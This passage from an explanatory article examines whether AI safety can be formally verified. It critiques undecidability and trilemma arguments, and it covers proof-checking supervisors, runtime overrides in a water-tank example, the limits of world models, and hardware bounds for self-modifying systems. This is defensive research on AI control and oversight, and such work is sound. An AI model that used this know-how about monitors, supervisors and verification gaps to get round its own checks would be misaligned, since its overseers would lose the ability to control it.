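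Building a system from verified parts raises a similar problem. A finite sequence of steps that each halt will also halt, but some other properties are lost when parts are combined. If two components each prescribe at most 5 milligrams of a drug and the maximum safe dose is 5 milligrams, each is safe alone, but together they may prescribe 10. The developers therefore need a proof for each way of combining the parts as well as for each part. Nobody has a set of components and combining rules that preserves a property like "gives harmless advice".

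### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that guaranteed halting is not enough. The preprint considers systems that match humans at most intellectual tasks and can rewrite their own programs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system. But a self-modifying system might turn into any other finite system, so Gumbau Mezquita argues that the guarantee must cover all of them.

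The logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true of all finite structures. A finite structure can be a table that records a machine's run. For any Turing machine *M*, one can write the statement "this table is not a complete record of *M* running until it halts". The statement is true of every finite table exactly when *M* never halts.

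The proof requires tables of every size. If a system can never use more than a certain amount of memory, it can only turn into finitely many others, and checking them all is possible in principle. Self-modification alone doesn't make verification undecidable. The system would also need a supply of hardware with no fixed limit, which people can refuse to provide.

Gumbau Mezquita's other main argument concerns the next version of a system. An update rule turns each program into a successor. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

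The paper's own example shows that this inference is wrong. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and its successor gives an answer for no input except 0. No successor is ever safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly predicts whether the next version is safe. Whether the current program is safe is undecidable, but the inference assumes we already know that.

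A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe. Suppose the successor adds 2 to all of the current program's answers if the answer to input 0 is even, and never answers anything if it is odd. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. If the first program answers 0 to every input, its successors will answer 2, 4, 6, and so on. Every version is different but still safe by the example's standard.

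For some update rules, however, the safety of the next version is undecidable even if the current version is safe. For example, a rule might treat the current program's output on input 0 as the number of another program, and produce a successor that waits for that other program to halt before answering anything. Designers who want to keep a safety guarantee have to avoid such rules, for instance by accepting only updates that come with a proof of safety.

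The paper also argues that using one AGI to supervise another would require an endless chain of supervisors, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor of its own. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small, fixed program can check a proof about a system far larger than itself, and people only have to establish once that this program is correct. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses proof checking, and objects that the system could not carry out safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That would be a real loss of usefulness, but it would not make the system less safe.

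### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a revised version of *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, presents a trilemma. A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three.

Half of the argument comes from complexity theory. Verification is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which data pass through the layers once, and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal notes that language models in use have fixed context windows and limited precision, so only NP-hardness applies to them. If P differs from NP, NP-hardness is enough to prove the trilemma for a verifier that has to handle every network, but it doesn't show that the particular network a developer wants to use is hard to verify. The paper also says that deciding "any non-trivial alignment property" is NP-hard, which is too strong because a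 single run decides some non-trivial properties.

The other half is that a verifier with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, and a bad network might give the same outputs as a good one on all of them. This is a serious problem for someone who can only run the network, but the verifier in the paper can also read its weights.

Agarwal's example shows the difference between testing a classifier on inputs and reading its parameter. The classifier has a single parameter θ and receives numbers between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for every number above θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. According to the paper, no verifier can distinguish a classifier with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06 without trying an input between these two numbers. But anyone who has the parameter can compare it with 0.05.

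Agarwal also claims, mistakenly, that this second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. In that case, a fast verifier could read the weights of any ReLU network and correctly decide whether it has the properties that Katz and colleagues studied. For verifiers that read the weights, the trilemma therefore depends on NP-hardness alone. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar mistake in arguing that a verifier that always finishes can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, because a one-line proof that the program "return 0" always returns 0 covers infinitely many inputs.

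An experiment in the paper is meant to confirm the trilemma. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs so that its output would be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Simple range tracking proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but failed for boxes covering 64% or more. This failure reflects a weakness of range tracking, not a deeper limit, because 32 ReLUs with two inputs divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is a linear formula on each. A computer could check every piece almost instantly to see whether the property holds.

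Agarwal's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed theorem. A safety claim should specify which inputs it covers, how often it may be wrong, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content on the company's own test prompts, but this result doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on other prompts.

### Proofs about a model of the world

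Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI systems around proofs from the start is the only way to guarantee control over AI that is more capable than people, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Powerful AI could search for the proofs, and a simple program that people trust could check them. Undecidability does not prevent this, because a system without a proof would not be allowed to run.

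*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach that requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves like the model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

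For example, suppose a large neural network controls a water tank's drain to save energy. In the world model, at most 3 litres a minute flow in, and the open drain removes 5 litres a minute. The specification requires the tank never to hold more than 100 litres. Once a minute, a small program measures the water, and if there are more than 90 litres, it overrides the network and keeps the drain open until the next measurement. If the tank holds at most 90 litres at one measurement, it holds at most 93 until the next. Once the program opens the drain, the amount falls by at least 2 litres a minute. A tank that starts with at most 90 litres will therefore never hold more than 93, whatever the network does.

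The small program is a judge like the one Melo and colleagues propose, and the world model contains the information this judge needs. If leaves block the drain, the water can pass 100 litres within three minutes, and the proof would still be valid but would no longer apply to this tank.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as its model is accurate. Engineers can model a water tank well enough, but many of the dangers people fear from AI involve things nobody can model in such detail. In one of Dickson's examples, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce a harmful sequence would require a model of what any sequence could do in a human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Someone would also have to check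 that each physical device matches the one in the proof, and keep checking, because parts wear out and people tamper with them.

These objections don't rule out every useful guarantee. A model can over-approximate the world, as Astrée does with programs. The tank's model, for example, predicts only the maximum inflow. A DNA machine could make only sequences on an approved list, which requires no model of the body beyond what whoever wrote the list relied on. But it would then refuse new sequences that might be valuable, and researchers often buy such a machine to make those. This kind of caution restricts a system more when the system is supposed to do more in situations that nobody has foreseen.

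Later work on language models also gives conditional guarantees. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents 22 types of certificate for parts of a system built around a language model, with proofs in the Lean proof assistant. One type limits how sensitive a text's embedding is to edits. The theorem behind it is always valid, but it is useful only when a certain inequality holds for the text. In tests, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, which are the texts an attacker would be most likely to use.

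### What restricted hardware contributes

A compiled program on a statically scheduled chip cannot run HaltHarm for every *T*, so the undecidability arguments do not apply to the chip's own computation. They do apply if the host restarts the chip in an open-ended loop. A fixed limit on the whole system's memory and running time is more effective because it also covers systems that rewrite themselves. People can impose such a limit on any computer.

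The chip has a different advantage for people who want to build systems around proofs. Engineers designed the hardware to behave like the model in the compiler, so the chip is a small part of the physical world with an unusually accurate model. The proof about the water tank assumes that the small program checks the level every minute and that nothing delays it. A chip with a fixed running time makes this assumption much safer, though it can't prevent other physical problems, such as leaves blocking the drain.
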